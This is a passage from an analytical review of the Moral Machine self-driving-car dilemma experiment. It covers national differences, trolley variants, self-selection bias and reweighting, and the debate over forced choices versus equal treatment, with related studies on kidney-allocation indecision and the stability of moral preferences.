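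The researchers took these correlations as evidence that the data are sound even though the respondents were self-selected, since random or playful clicks would be unlikely to line up with income statistics and the World Values Survey. That is a fair argument, and a pattern in the supplement supports it. If weak preferences in some countries only reflected careless clicking, all the preferences in those countries would be weaker. Countries with a strong preference for sparing the larger group did tend to have a strong preference for sparing the young (a correlation of 0.65), but neither preference correlated much with the preference for sparing humans over pets (0.11 and 0.004).

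These correlations are moderate, however. A one-standard-deviation improvement in the rule of law was associated with an increase of only 3.4 percentage points in the preference for people who cross legally. Cultural and geographical distance from the United States together accounted for 18% of the variation among 65 countries in how far their moral preferences differed from American ones. The indicators also overlap, because rich countries tend to be individualistic and to have strong courts. Awad and colleagues report that the relationships held in regressions that controlled for several such factors, but they do not claim to have found the causes. Another weakness is that the individualism scale rests largely on the answers of IBM employees around the world.

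### Whether morality differs by country

Press coverage emphasized these differences, as in Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save*, which appeared within days of the *Nature* article. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* confirmed from the project's public data file that all 130 countries had a positive AMCE for sparing the young, the larger group and people of higher status. Mind Matters (2018) was therefore wrong to report that people in China and Japan were more likely to spare the old than the young.

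The way the project presents its results makes the mistake easy. The Moral Machine results visualiser draws a country's profile against a grey area for the world average, so a preference weaker than average can look like no preference at all. The public portal ranks 117 countries and rescales their AMCEs to run from 0 to 1:

score = (country's AMCE − smallest AMCE) / (largest AMCE − smallest AMCE)

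The country with the weakest preference always scores 0.00 and the one with the strongest 1.00, however small the difference between them. On sparing the larger group, the United States scores 0.68 and Japan 0.00, even though Japanese respondents chose the larger group in most cases.

On sparing the young, China scores 0.10, Japan 0.28, the United States 0.63 and Mexico 0.68. These scores can be converted back into approximate AMCEs. The largest AMCE for age on the portal is 0.585, apparently because the portal omits Guernsey and Réunion, two small territories with higher values. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* also reports how much the scores shift when those two are included, which implies a smallest AMCE of about 0.32. The AMCE is then about 0.35 for China, 0.39 for Japan and 0.49 for the United States, which means that Chinese respondents spared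 the younger group in about 67% of cases, Japanese respondents in 70% and Americans in 74%.

Countries mostly agreed on the direction of each preference but differed in its strength. The exceptions involve weak preferences. Respondents in a few countries did not favour female characters, and where a country's AMCE for sparing pedestrians or staying on course is close to zero, its sign means little.

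Two countries that both favour the young and the many could still disagree about whether to spare one child or three elderly people, depending on how strong each preference is. The Moral Machine is poorly suited to testing this because it set age against number only in the random dilemma. The strength of preferences also affects how people will receive a rule. Awad told PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* that a universal code would be challenging because the same rule could be more acceptable in some countries than in others.

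The researchers end the *Nature* article by saying that agreement within broad regions of the world gives some hope for a shared machine ethics, but they warn in the supplement that universal regulations "face an uphill battle". The results support that hope more strongly for sparing humans over pets and many people over few than for sparing people of higher social status. People in some countries spared the higher-status group 60% of the time, and people in others did so 75% of the time.

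### The same question with trolleys

The site also had a Classic mode, which posed the trolley problem without self-driving cars. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people who had judged three versions of the problem between June 2017 and March 2019, in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. They included only countries where at least 200 users had answered all three.

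In Switch, a person can pull a lever to divert a trolley from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. Loop is the same except that the side track leads back to the five, so the trolley stops only because it hits the one person. In Footbridge, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Averaged over countries, 81% of respondents chose to sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge.

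The order was the same in all 42 countries. Earlier data had been less clear, particularly for the small gap between Switch and Loop. A previous project had found a statistically significant difference between those two in only 11 of 19 countries, but its national samples were much smaller. In the new data, that gap was similarly small in all the countries with large samples. The gap between Loop and Footbridge was about twice as big and varied a lot even among countries with large samples, which suggests that culture has more influence on how people feel about pushing someone.

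Overall, Americans accepted sacrificing one person much more often than people in China or Japan did, as previous studies had found. But the United States was among the most accepting Western countries, and China and Japan were among the least accepting Eastern ones, so comparing only these countries exaggerates the gap between East and West.

Awad and colleagues attribute part of the variation to relational mobility, meaning how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Other research had shown that people trust someone less if that person endorses the sacrifice. They argue that holding this view is riskier where friends are hard to replace. Across 23 countries, relational mobility correlated with acceptance of the sacrifice at 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge, and the association held after controlling for individualism, wealth and religiosity.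 However, it came mostly from a handful of Asian countries, and the research on trust covered only Western societies. Young, college-educated men also made up about a third of the sample.

Later work has largely confirmed the shared order. For *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), Bago and colleagues ran experiments in 45 countries, which they grouped into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters. In all three clusters, people were less willing to accept a sacrifice that required physical force against the victim. According to the review *Beyond Trolleyology*, respondents in all 45 countries accepted the sacrifice more readily in the switch case than in the footbridge case.

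Bago and colleagues found no strong association between individualism and people's judgements, whereas individualism was one of the best predictors in the Moral Machine data. Both results could be right, because sparing the larger group on the Moral Machine never required anyone to touch a victim, and half the time it only required letting the car go straight on. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat the link between individualism and saving more people as a general fact about moral judgement.

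The reason for the shared order is also unclear. Awad and colleagues thought that basic cognitive processes explain a pattern found everywhere better than cultural norms do. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they gave no evidence for this. Nearly all these respondents could also reach an online survey in a major language, and few studies have included people who could not. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes one, in which indigenous people in the remote Yalimo valley in Papua, Indonesia, were less inclined than Canadians to judge by the greater good.

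## Who answered: a self-selected sample

Everyone in the Moral Machine data chose to take part. Rahwan (2018) states in *Reporting Summary*, the methods form that *Nature* publishes alongside an article, that "The sample is self-selected." A pollster, by contrast, draws a random sample from the population she wants to describe.

Forty million decisions don't solve this problem. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many answers halve it. Self-selection bias comes from the difference between people who turn up and people who don't, and it stays the same however many turn up in the same way. For any average,

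bias = (1 − f) × (average among visitors − average among non-visitors)

where *f* is the share of the population that visited. The site's 2.3 million users were about three in every ten thousand people alive, so 1 − *f* is practically 1 and almost the whole difference remains. Suppose that visitors spare the younger group 74.5% of the time and that everybody else would do so 69.5% of the time. The estimate is five points too high after a thousand decisions and still five points too high after 40 million. A pollster who put one dilemma each to 100 randomly chosen people would typically miss by about as much.

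### Who the visitors were

The team learned about its visitors through the optional survey. Rahwan reports ages and sexes for 586,000 users aged 15 to 75, about a quarter of the total. The regressions on personal traits used 492,921 people, presumably because the others skipped a question. Of the 586,000, 27% were women and 2% chose "other", so about 70% were men. Most had been to college, and most were in their twenties or thirties. According to *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), which reuses the survey answers, a majority were under 30.

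The site's Classic mode gives more detail about who took part, though its users may differ somewhat from those of the main mode. About 20,000 of its 70,000 participants filled in the survey. Of those who did, three quarters were men, three quarters were younger than 32, 73% had a college education, and 36% were all three. They averaged 37 on a scale from 0 (progressive) to 100 (conservative), and 25 on a scale from 0 (not religious) to 100 (religious). Awad and colleagues acknowledge "clear signs of self-selection" in this sample.

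People selected themselves twice, first by visiting the site and then by answering the survey. The team found that survey takers' preferences were close to those of visitors who skipped the survey. It cannot make the same comparison with people who never visited, because it has no answers from them.

### How much each country counts

The global averages weight each country by its number of visitors. The United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France are among the best represented, and the largest national sample made up about a fifth of all users.

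Awad and colleagues discuss two alternative weightings in their supplement. Weighting countries equally would make Luxembourg count as much as China. Weighting them by population would make the visitors from China and India, whoever they were, represent more than a third of humanity. The team thought all three schemes were defensible but open to criticism, and kept its original one.

The choice of country weights cannot reverse the strongest preferences. The AMCE for sparing the young was between roughly 0.3 and 0.6 in each of the 130 countries, so any weighted average of them also lies in that range. Weighting by population would probably lower the global figure of 0.49, because visitors from China and several other large Asian countries favoured the young less strongly.

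Random error also matters in the smallest samples. If the 101 people in the smallest one each finished one session, together they made about 200 decisions on age, which gives the AMCE a margin of error of about ±0.12. That is nearly as large as the gap between China and the United States on this preference, which was about 0.14.

### Reweighting the American answers

Post-stratification is the usual repair for a lopsided sample. The analyst divides people into cells by traits such as age and sex, looks up how common each cell is in the population, and reweights the answers:

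weight of a cell = the cell's share of the population / the cell's share of the sample

Women were 28% of respondents but are about half of the public, so weighting by sex alone counts each woman's answer about 1.8 times and each man's about 0.7 times. The weighted result lies midway between the men's figure and the women's. If women's AMCE for sparing female characters is 0.12 above men's, which is the most likely reading of the team's regression, this weighting raises the overall figure by less than 0.03.

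Awad and colleagues did a fuller reweighting for American survey takers, using population shares from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2012 to 2016, which has 15 million records. They divided the population into 300 cells by age (six bands), sex (two), income (five bands) and education (five levels). The Moral Machine had American respondents in 280 of these cells. The team discarded the other 20, which held less than 4% of the population, and recalculated the nine preferences with the new weights. Only the preference for pedestrians over passengers clearly changed. The five strongest effects kept their order and changed little in size.

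This is good evidence that the surplus of young men did not produce the main American results, but it depends on the assumption that, within each cell, people who visited the site would choose like people who did not. Awad and colleagues call this a strong assumption. A 68-year-old woman with a low income and no degree who plays 13 rounds of the Moral Machine is unusual among her peers just for having visited the site. The method uses her answers to represent many women who would never have opened the page, and the fewer visitors a cell contains, the more each one counts.

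The four traits also omit others that may matter more. The census files contain nothing on religion or politics, yet religiosity had some of the largest effects in the team's regressions. Awad and colleagues found that visitors one standard deviation more religious were less inclined to spare people who crossed legally (by 0.08) and fit people (by 0.06), and more inclined to spare pedestrians (by 0.06). These seem to be changes in probability. If so, a public one standard deviation more religious than the visitors would spare the fitter group six percentage points less often, which would eliminate the preference in a country where visitors spared that group 55% of the time.

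The test also covers only one country. Repeating it for the other 129 would require comparable census data for each. The team cited the difficulty of getting these data as a reason for leaving its main results unweighted.

### Visitors as early adopters

The team accepted the sample as it stood on the grounds that it resembles the technically minded internet users who will probably adopt self-driving cars first. As a rough check, the survey behind Pew Research Center's *Americans cautious about the deployment of driverless cars* found that 37% of US adults would want to ride in a driverless car, including 46% of men and 27% of women. Men would therefore make up about 63% of willing riders, not far from their 70% on the website. Willing riders were also more educated than average, as the visitors were. Age fits less well. Adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older ones to want a ride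 (47% against 25%), but roughly three in ten willing riders would still be 50 or older, and the website had few visitors of that age.

Even a perfect sample of early adopters would not fully serve the team's purpose, because the team argues that the wider public must also accept self-driving cars on the roads. People who never buy one will still cross the street in front of one, and 45% of Pew's respondents said they would not feel comfortable sharing the road with driverless cars.

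Awad and colleagues add that their visitors were less unusual than the participants in most psychology experiments. That is probably true, but psychologists seldom use those experiments to measure what the world's public expects.

### What the cultural correlations can show

The team's other defence is that its national results line up with independent measures of culture and wealth, which careless clicking would hardly produce.

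The defence works less well against bias, because a bias that is the same in every country does not change the correlations. If the young men who play such games favoured the young by ten points more than their compatriots did in every country, every national figure would be ten points too high, but the correlations would be unchanged. The correlations therefore support the ordering of countries but do not test the size of the preferences.

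The Moral Machine site was available in ten languages and needed an internet connection, so it probably reached a smaller and more privileged part of the population in poor countries than in rich ones. Some of the apparent link between a country's wealth and its respondents' preferences could come from that difference in who answered.

### Surveys with chosen samples

A more direct test is to put similar questions to people the researchers picked. In 2020, Awad and colleagues knew of no group that had tried this with nationally representative samples in 42 countries, but some surveys cover single countries.

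The closest comparison is a Swedish survey reported in *Should it stay, or swerve* (2024). Habla, Kataria and colleagues invited 2,500 members of an online panel run by the University of Gothenburg, stratified by sex, age and education. The survey ran in March and April 2017, while the Moral Machine was still collecting data. The 1,317 people who answered at least one dilemma were 49 years old on average, the same as Swedish adults, and 54% were men. Some self-selection remains, because panel members have agreed to answer surveys and about half of those invited did not answer these questions, but the respondents had not sought out a website about the subject.

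In the Swedish dilemma, a rock falls onto the road in front of a self-driving car. The car can drive into it and kill everyone on board, or swerve and kill the pedestrians in the other lane. Each respondent saw one of three versions and made ten choices, with one to five people on each side.

| Pedestrians | Choices that spared the pedestrians | Choices that saved the larger group | Passengers whose deaths the average respondent would accept to save one pedestrian |
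|---|---|---|---|
| Adults crossing properly | 78% | 67% | 4.4 |
| Adults crossing on red | 61% | 66% | 2.4 |
| Ten-year-old children | 89% | 64% | 5.9 |

The Swedes leaned the same way as the website's visitors on age, law and number. They protected children more than adults and gave less protection to people who crossed on red. They saved the larger group in about two thirds of the choices where the sizes differed. That is a little below the 70 to 80% in the Moral Machine's countries, but in Sweden saving the larger group often meant steering into pedestrians. Only 20% of respondents saved the larger group every time they could. Respondents' sex, age, education and income made no significant difference to whether they did so, which fits the small effect of the American reweighting.

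The results for pedestrians are harder to reconcile. In 78% of choices, Swedes spared adults who were crossing properly, compared with 50 to 60% for pedestrians on the Moral Machine. The design explains at least part of the gap. In the Swedish survey, sparing the pedestrians always meant staying on course, so a preference for pedestrians and a preference for staying on course favored the same choice. The two groups also differed in little besides size, while most Moral Machine scenes offered another difference, such as age or species, that could settle the choice.

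Pew found the opposite preference. When it asked whose safety a driverless car should put first in an unavoidable accident, 40% of US adults chose the passengers, 18% chose the people outside, and 41% were unsure. Pew showed no picture and didn't say how many people were at risk. Because the results differ so much, the wording of the question probably matters more than who answers it.

Other surveys are less representative but add some support. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues, 2022) lists 13 studies of public views on such crashes, two of which used Moral Machine data. In 12 of them, people mostly preferred to save the larger group, though in two of these 12 they spared pedestrians when the numbers were equal or the car held only one or two people. Most of the studies had fewer than 2,000 participants, and several used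 driving simulators or virtual reality, so their samples may share some of the website's skew. One of the larger studies, *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, collected more than 12,000 decisions in the United States and Denmark. According to Habla and colleagues, it also found that people favoured children and were more willing to sacrifice pedestrians who broke the rules. British and American samples also showed the website's pattern when they had to choose between two groups.

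Takaguchi and colleagues' own surveys used small convenience samples in Britain and Japan. Most British respondents wanted to buy a car that would save the most people or their own family, while Japanese respondents preferred one that would save pedestrians. Morita and Managi's survey in *Causes of Social Dilemma* drew 14,829 responses from all over Japan. They found the same conflict as in the United States between the cars people consider moral and the cars they want for themselves.

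### Which findings are most at risk

Self-selection is least likely to have reversed the strongest preferences, because only an enormous bias could do so. Visitors spared the younger group 74.5% of the time, so the public could be indifferent to age only if non-visitors chose the younger group about 25 percentage points less often. No respondent trait in the team's regressions had a coefficient above 0.1. The preferences for sparing humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones were even stronger. All three preferences had the same direction in every demographic group the team examined, and the Swedish survey supports the two it tested.

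The exact sizes of these preferences are less certain, and so is the order of those with similar strength. The weak preferences are the most vulnerable to bias. Visitors let the car stay on course 53% of the time, and a bias of three points would be enough to produce that result from a public with no preference. The preference for pedestrians is the least certain, because it was weak to begin with, changed when the team reweighted the American answers, and is very different in Sweden and in Pew's survey.

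Comparisons between countries are also less reliable where samples are small. The clusters are based on standardised scores, which magnify small differences between national averages, so the answers of a hundred or so people who happened to find the website could determine which cluster their country joined.

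## What changes when people may answer "treat them equally"

The Moral Machine posed every dilemma as a forced choice between two outcomes, so visitors could not abstain or say that the car should treat both groups equally. Even a sample that mirrored the world's population would have faced the same restriction. A visitor who thought a car should ignore age still had to let either the younger or the older group die, and the analysis counted that choice as evidence about age.

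In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, a critique that *Nature* published in March 2020, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill argue that such a method can hardly detect a wish for equal treatment because it assumes unequal treatment. They reran a simplified version of the experiment and gave some people the additional option of equal treatment.

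### Three experiments with an extra answer

In April 2019 the researchers recruited 3,003 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants for online research. They tried to match each country's population on age, gender and ethnicity, and came close, though older Americans were somewhat underrepresented. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons.

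Survey respondents answered eight general questions, one for each of the Moral Machine's preferences except humans over pets. One random group of 1,129 respondents chose between two policies, such as programming cars to kill elderly people and save children, or the reverse. The other 1,223 could also answer that cars should treat the lives of children and elderly people equally.

When people had to choose which side to save, their preferences ran in the same directions as on the website, and 87.7% chose to save women over men. When people could also answer "treat them equally", 97.9% chose to treat men and women equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving many people or few.

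The preferences had the same direction as the Moral Machine's but differed in size. On the website, people spared the female side in 50 to 65% of gender dilemmas, depending on the country. Those scenes usually included another factor that could decide the choice, such as a red light or a passenger, whereas the survey question mentioned only gender. When gender is the only difference, even a slight preference can produce a near-unanimous vote, and the other group's answers suggest that the preference was very slight.

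The exclusions may have inflated the support for equality a little. One attention check asked whether respondents had been able to choose equal treatment, so it removed people who had overlooked that answer. If about 1,500 people saw the version with three answers, the researchers dropped some 280 of them. Even if all 280 had wanted to save women, about 80% of the 1,500 would still have chosen equal treatment.

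A more serious worry is that "treat equally" was the only answer that did not mention killing. In a second study, in July 2019, Bigman and Gray asked 843 Americans from Mechanical Turk the same questions but reworded the third answer to say that the car would decide who to save and who to kill without considering their personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). The exception was obeying the law, where 53.1% preferred to spare the people who did.

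A third study asked 993 Americans which of two self-driving cars should be allowed on the road. One car decided using only structural features, such as how many people it would save or whether it would have to swerve. The other also used personal features such as age, gender and status. The car that ignored personal features got 89.9% of the votes. This result shows less than it seems to, because people had to choose between two bundles of features. Someone who wanted cars to protect children, but was appalled by the idea of ranking people by status, could only vote for the car that ignored both age and status.

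### The thought experiment about race

The Moral Machine's dilemmas did not involve race, religion or disability. Bigman and Gray ask readers to imagine that people had been made to choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but Bigman and Gray argue that this would not mean people want to share the road with racist cars. They apply the same reasoning to the features the website did include, and ask whether people truly want sexist, ageist and classist cars.

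The argument depends on a difference between what people do under pressure and what they would endorse as a rule. Bigman and Gray concede that people often discriminate, but add that even those whose behaviour perpetuates inequality often say they favour equality when asked. If a legislator wants to know which rule the public would accept, these stated views matter at least as much as people's biased choices.

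The analogy works well for status and gender, but less well for age. Few people would defend a rule that favours white pedestrians, while many would openly defend one that favours children. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* explains how someone who believes in equality could favour children. Equal treatment rules out any use of age, but equal consideration of everyone's interests allows it because a child has more years of well-being to lose. In the paper's driving experiment, when participants had to hit one of two people, about 90% saved a child over an adult or an elderly person, and 72% saved an adult over an elderly person.

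Forced-choice studies agree that age matters a lot. *How does the method change what we measure?*, which compares virtual reality with written surveys, concludes that when the number of victims is equal, age appears to be the most decisive factor, followed by gender. So it matters whether people still prefer to spare the young when they may answer "treat them equally".

### The reply from the Moral Machine team

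Awad, Dsouza and colleagues published a reply alongside the critique in *Nature*. They accept that the way researchers measure preferences can affect the results, and that visitors to the website had no way to state a preference for equality. But they defend their method on several grounds and present new data.

They argue first that visitors could have expressed a preference for equal treatment indirectly. The two outcomes in every scene differed in at least two respects, so someone who thought cars should ignore age could choose based on another difference. If millions had done so, the team writes, age would have ranked last among the nine preferences.

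This would hold only if nearly all visitors had done so. If 51% of visitors had ignored age and the other 49% had always spared the younger group, the AMCE would still be the published 0.49, and age would still rank near the top. For status, where national AMCEs ran from about 0.2 to 0.5, between half and four fifths of visitors could have ignored the feature. These are extreme cases, since all the remaining visitors would have to spare the same group every time, but they show that the clicks alone are not enough to rule out a majority for equal treatment.

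Ignoring age was also harder than it sounds. In an age dilemma between two groups of pedestrians with no signals, the only other difference was whether the car stayed on course or swerved. Visitors who wanted to ignore age had to follow a rule such as never swerving, or click at random. The site mentioned neither option, and it showed detailed drawings of the people at risk.

The second argument concerns framing, the effect that the wording of a question has on the answers. "Treat equally" sounds pleasant, but the car still kills somebody. Awad and colleagues point out that one could describe the same policy as letting the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which is just as accurate and much less attractive. They note that Bigman and Gray's own rewording, which is somewhere between the two, reduced the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of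 the questions. (The published reply garbles these figures, but the accepted manuscript gives them correctly.)

Support for equal treatment fell more for age than for gender. It dropped from 77.3% to 61.1% for age and from 97.9% to 92.6% for gender, according to *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025). Some of the drop may come from the respondents, who changed between the two studies along with the wording. The first study used samples of Americans and Britons built to resemble their countries, and the second used whoever signed up on Mechanical Turk.

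### What people did with the sliders

The new data came from the optional page of sliders, which the team had left out of its 2018 analysis. The age slider, for example, ran from a baby on the left to an elderly person on the right, and users could drag it towards the lives they thought more important to save. They could set it to the middle if they wanted cars to treat both equally. Awad and colleagues consider this close to Bigman and Gray's method but free of loaded language, because the midpoint had no label. They analysed slider responses from 585,531 people.

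Four preferences that were strong in the dilemmas stayed strong on the slider: sparing humans, larger groups, the young and people who cross legally. The preferences for staying on course and for sparing pedestrians, fit people and women stayed weak, and the midpoint was the most common answer for each. Only the preference about social status changed, from favouring high-status characters in the dilemmas to most often treating high and low status equally on the slider. Awad and colleagues accept Bigman and Gray's point on status. They think that the choices in the dilemmas may have revealed an implicit bias, and that users would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it.

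The sliders are weaker evidence on the other features because users saw them straight after 13 forced choices, and the software used those choices to set where each slider started. The starting position was a rough estimate of the user's own preference rather than the middle. Someone who had just let two older groups die would probably have found the age slider already set towards the baby. Moving it to the middle would have taken effort and meant contradicting the choices they had just made.

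The team answered that more than 99% of users moved at least one slider, and that the results looked similar when it counted only the sliders that people had moved. But 581,496 users moved the most popular slider, which accounts for almost all of the 99%, and only 190,862, about a third of users, moved the least popular one. Counting only moved sliders excludes people who accepted the starting position without thinking, but it does not remove that position's influence on people who moved the slider only part of the way.

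The status sliders started out favouring high-status characters because of the dilemmas, but users moved them back to the middle. This reversal is the most convincing finding on the page because users made it despite the influence of the starting position. The age sliders started on the same side as users' final answers, so we cannot tell how many people would have chosen equality if they had started from the middle. The missing label may also have hidden some support for equality, since users had to guess that the middle meant equal treatment and then hit it exactly.

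### What "equally" would require of the car

Even a sincere choice of equal treatment doesn't settle what the car should do. Bigman later took up this problem with Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair. They describe a car that is heading for a woman and can save her only by swerving into a man. The car could always stay on course or choose at random. Both rules ignore gender, but the woman dies under the first, while the second gives both people the same chance of survival.

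They therefore replace the word "equality" with "impartiality", as the philosopher Bernard Gert uses it. A choice is impartial with respect to a consideration, such as gender, if that consideration has no influence on it. Excluding gender still leaves open how to choose, so the car also needs a decision rule, a procedure fixed in advance for each kind of case. Staying on course, choosing at random and alternating between the two outcomes are all impartial rules, but they can conflict with common sense unless they are combined. Suppose that a car will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. Never swerving kills both, and a random choice among all three options may kill both too. A sensible rule would first discard the option with two deaths and then choose at random between the others.

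A November 2023 survey of 102 people on Prolific tested which impartial rules people like. It used three pairs: a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. Each person saw each pair three times, with a different rule as the third answer each time: staying on course, choosing at random or alternating. These answers described what the car would do instead of promising equal treatment. For example, the alternation answer was that the car would sometimes kill the doctor and sometimes the homeless person.

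Respondents chose the impartial answer 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant a random choice and 61% when it meant alternating. The researchers suggest that staying on course appeals to people because it involves no deliberate decision to kill someone. *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?*, an earlier online survey of 330 people, found that respondents rated random decisions as the most just, but slightly more of them preferred decisions based on ethical rules.

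The differences between the features were larger than those between the rules.

| Feature | Bigman and Gray's second study: share who chose to ignore it | Moral Machine sliders: most common answer | Paulo and colleagues: share who chose an impartial rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.6% | Equal treatment | 89.5% |
| Fitness | 88.8% | Equal treatment | Not asked |
| Social status | 84.7% | Equal treatment | 73.5% |
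| Age | 61.1% | Favouring the young | 41.2% |
| Obeying the law | Less than 47% | Favouring the lawful | Not asked |

Respondents favored treating people equally regardless of gender under all four ways of asking, counting the original "treat equally" option, and regardless of status under every method that allowed that answer. The German ethics commission's ban on choosing victims by personal features therefore fits what most of these respondents wanted on gender and status, even if the website's dilemmas suggested otherwise.

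Age is still in dispute. Paulo and colleagues found that 58.8% preferred to save the child even when they could choose an impartial rule. They think the framing explains much of the difference from the earlier studies, because their respondents never saw the word "equally". Their sample was small, with a margin of error of about ten points, so a bare majority may still favor impartiality. But support for ignoring age fell from 77% to 61% to 41% as the answer described more concretely what the car would do, which suggests that people who like equality in general like it less when it means that the child may die.

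Paulo and colleagues also suspect that people may reject impartiality when a pedestrian helped cause the danger, for instance by jaywalking. Their study did not test this, but it would explain why obeying the law was the only personal feature that most people in Bigman and Gray's second study wanted the car to consider.

### What it means to refuse to choose

Awad and colleagues allow that the two methods may measure a single, stable set of preferences, or may bring out parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified". The best evidence on this comes from studies of kidney transplants that let people decline to choose or ask them the same question again. Participants read about two patients and decide which one gets the only available kidney.

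McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, gave 15 such pairs to two groups on Mechanical Turk. A group of 60 had to choose a patient. A group of 62 could also flip a coin, and did so in 275 of 930 decisions (30%). If these coin flips were ties that could be either left out or split evenly between the patients, the patient whom most people favoured would get the same share of the votes as in the group that had to choose.

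| How to count the votes | Share for the favoured patient |
|---|---|
| Choice between two patients only | 83% |
| Coin flip allowed, coin flips left out | 89% |
| Coin flip allowed, each flip split between the patients | 77% |

Neither method reproduces the forced result, and the differences are too large to be chance. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would rather have flipped a coin must have picked the favoured patient about 71% of the time when they had to choose, so they leaned one way but did not want to act on it. In one of the 15 questions, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient, compared with 35 of the 62 who could flip a coin instead.

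McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people must choose, they overwhelmingly give the kidney to the lighter drinker, but when they may flip a coin, most do that instead. McElfresh and colleagues argue that the forced question is biased against the heavier drinker. Bigman and Gray's first study found the same pattern for gender. Almost everyone saved women when they had to choose, but almost no one did when they could treat women and men equally. In both cases, forcing a choice made a real but tiny difference look decisive.

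Both groups still favoured the same patient in all 15 questions, although adding the coin changed how many people were willing to take sides. This supports a modest reading of the Moral Machine, in which the forced choices are a fair guide to which way people lean but a poor guide to whether they want anyone to act on those leanings.

People also refuse to choose for different reasons. Philosophers and psychologists have suggested that they may do so because the two options are nearly equal, neither is good enough, both deserve to win, or each is better in some ways and worse in others. People may also not want to "play god". In a larger study, in which each participant answered 40 questions, McElfresh and colleagues fitted a mathematical model of each reason to the answers of 106 people who had flipped a coin at least once. No single model fitted everybody. The best model had people flipping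 when the patients were nearly equal for 29 participants, and when both patients were very deserving for 22. The researchers were surprised that for 11 participants, the best model had people flipping when the patients were very different.

Bigman and Gray's third answer has the same ambiguity. Someone who picks "treat equally" may believe that using gender would be wrong, may see no difference worth acting on, or may want to avoid responsibility for a death. A legislator could use the first reason to argue for banning choices based on gender. The other two would give less reason for a ban, because those respondents might not object if somebody else made the choice.

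It is also hard to predict when a person will refuse to choose. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, trained statistical models on the same kidney answers. The models predicted about 77% of the choices when people had two options, but only about 65% when they could also flip a coin. Part of the drop comes from the extra option. But language models trained on the answers missed more than three quarters of the cases in which people had chosen the coin flip.

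### Asking the same question again

People with a settled preference should give the same answer a week later. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking people about pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, and the same six appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise them. Three of the six were meant to be clear cases and three to be controversial.

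In the second and larger of the two studies, 52 people answered at least half of the questions. They departed from their own usual answer 1% of the time or less in the clear cases and 12 to 14% of the time in the controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time to every repeated question. Careless clicking does not explain this, because a confirmation window let participants change each choice, and they did so in under 2% of the repeated cases. They also took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice. These inconsistent answers were most common where a person's other answers implied that the two patients were almost equally deserving.

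Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs of patients. The predictions matched on about 80% of pairs when both sessions were with the same person, only a little more than the 73% for two different people. They matched on 89% for a simulated participant who followed a fixed rule, so imperfect modelling accounts for only part of the disagreement between one person's sessions.

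The samples were small and mostly American, and the researchers warn that moral choices about self-driving cars might give very different results. But an earlier study they cite on trolley-type dilemmas is consistent with their findings. In that study, between 8 and 20% of participants changed their minds about whether someone should sacrifice some people to save others.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the kidney experiment on a larger scale. The 404 people analysed, who had each completed at least three sessions, changed their answers to the same question 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the patients differed in many conflicting ways.

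The effect of such wavering on the Moral Machine's figures depends on its cause. Suppose first that each visitor has a usual answer and departs from it at random in a share *e* of cases. Then

measured AMCE = (1 − 2*e*) × AMCE without the random departures

If *e* were 15%, a true AMCE of 0.70 for age would appear as 0.49. Random wavering therefore makes preferences look weaker and cannot have created the strong ones. It could still change their order, because people waver more on hard questions, so preferences on those questions would be understated more.

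But Keswani and colleagues found that not all the changes looked random. Some participants relied on fewer and fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or they may have worked out what they cared about by making the choices. Their early answers are the better guide in the first case, and their late answers in the second. Other participants kept changing how much weight they gave to each feature. Statistical models trained on their answers made more mistakes than models trained on steadier participants' answers, by 16 percentage points in one comparison.

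The equivalent question for the Moral Machine is whether a visitor's first click, last click or slider setting comes closest to what they think. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a record of choices, even one that spans weeks, is not enough to tell a considered change of mind from noise. Researchers would also need people's reasons, which the Moral Machine's dilemmas did not collect.

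## Certain deaths and perfect recognition: how unlike real driving the scenarios are

The Moral Machine's scenarios were unlike real driving in that every character was certain either to die or to survive, and visitors to the site knew exactly who each one was. Awad and colleagues concede that both assumptions are "technologically unrealistic" but say they needed them to keep the project tractable. Critics add that such crashes hardly ever happen. The evidence on each of these criticisms is different, though people often treat them as one.

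### Outcomes nobody can be sure of

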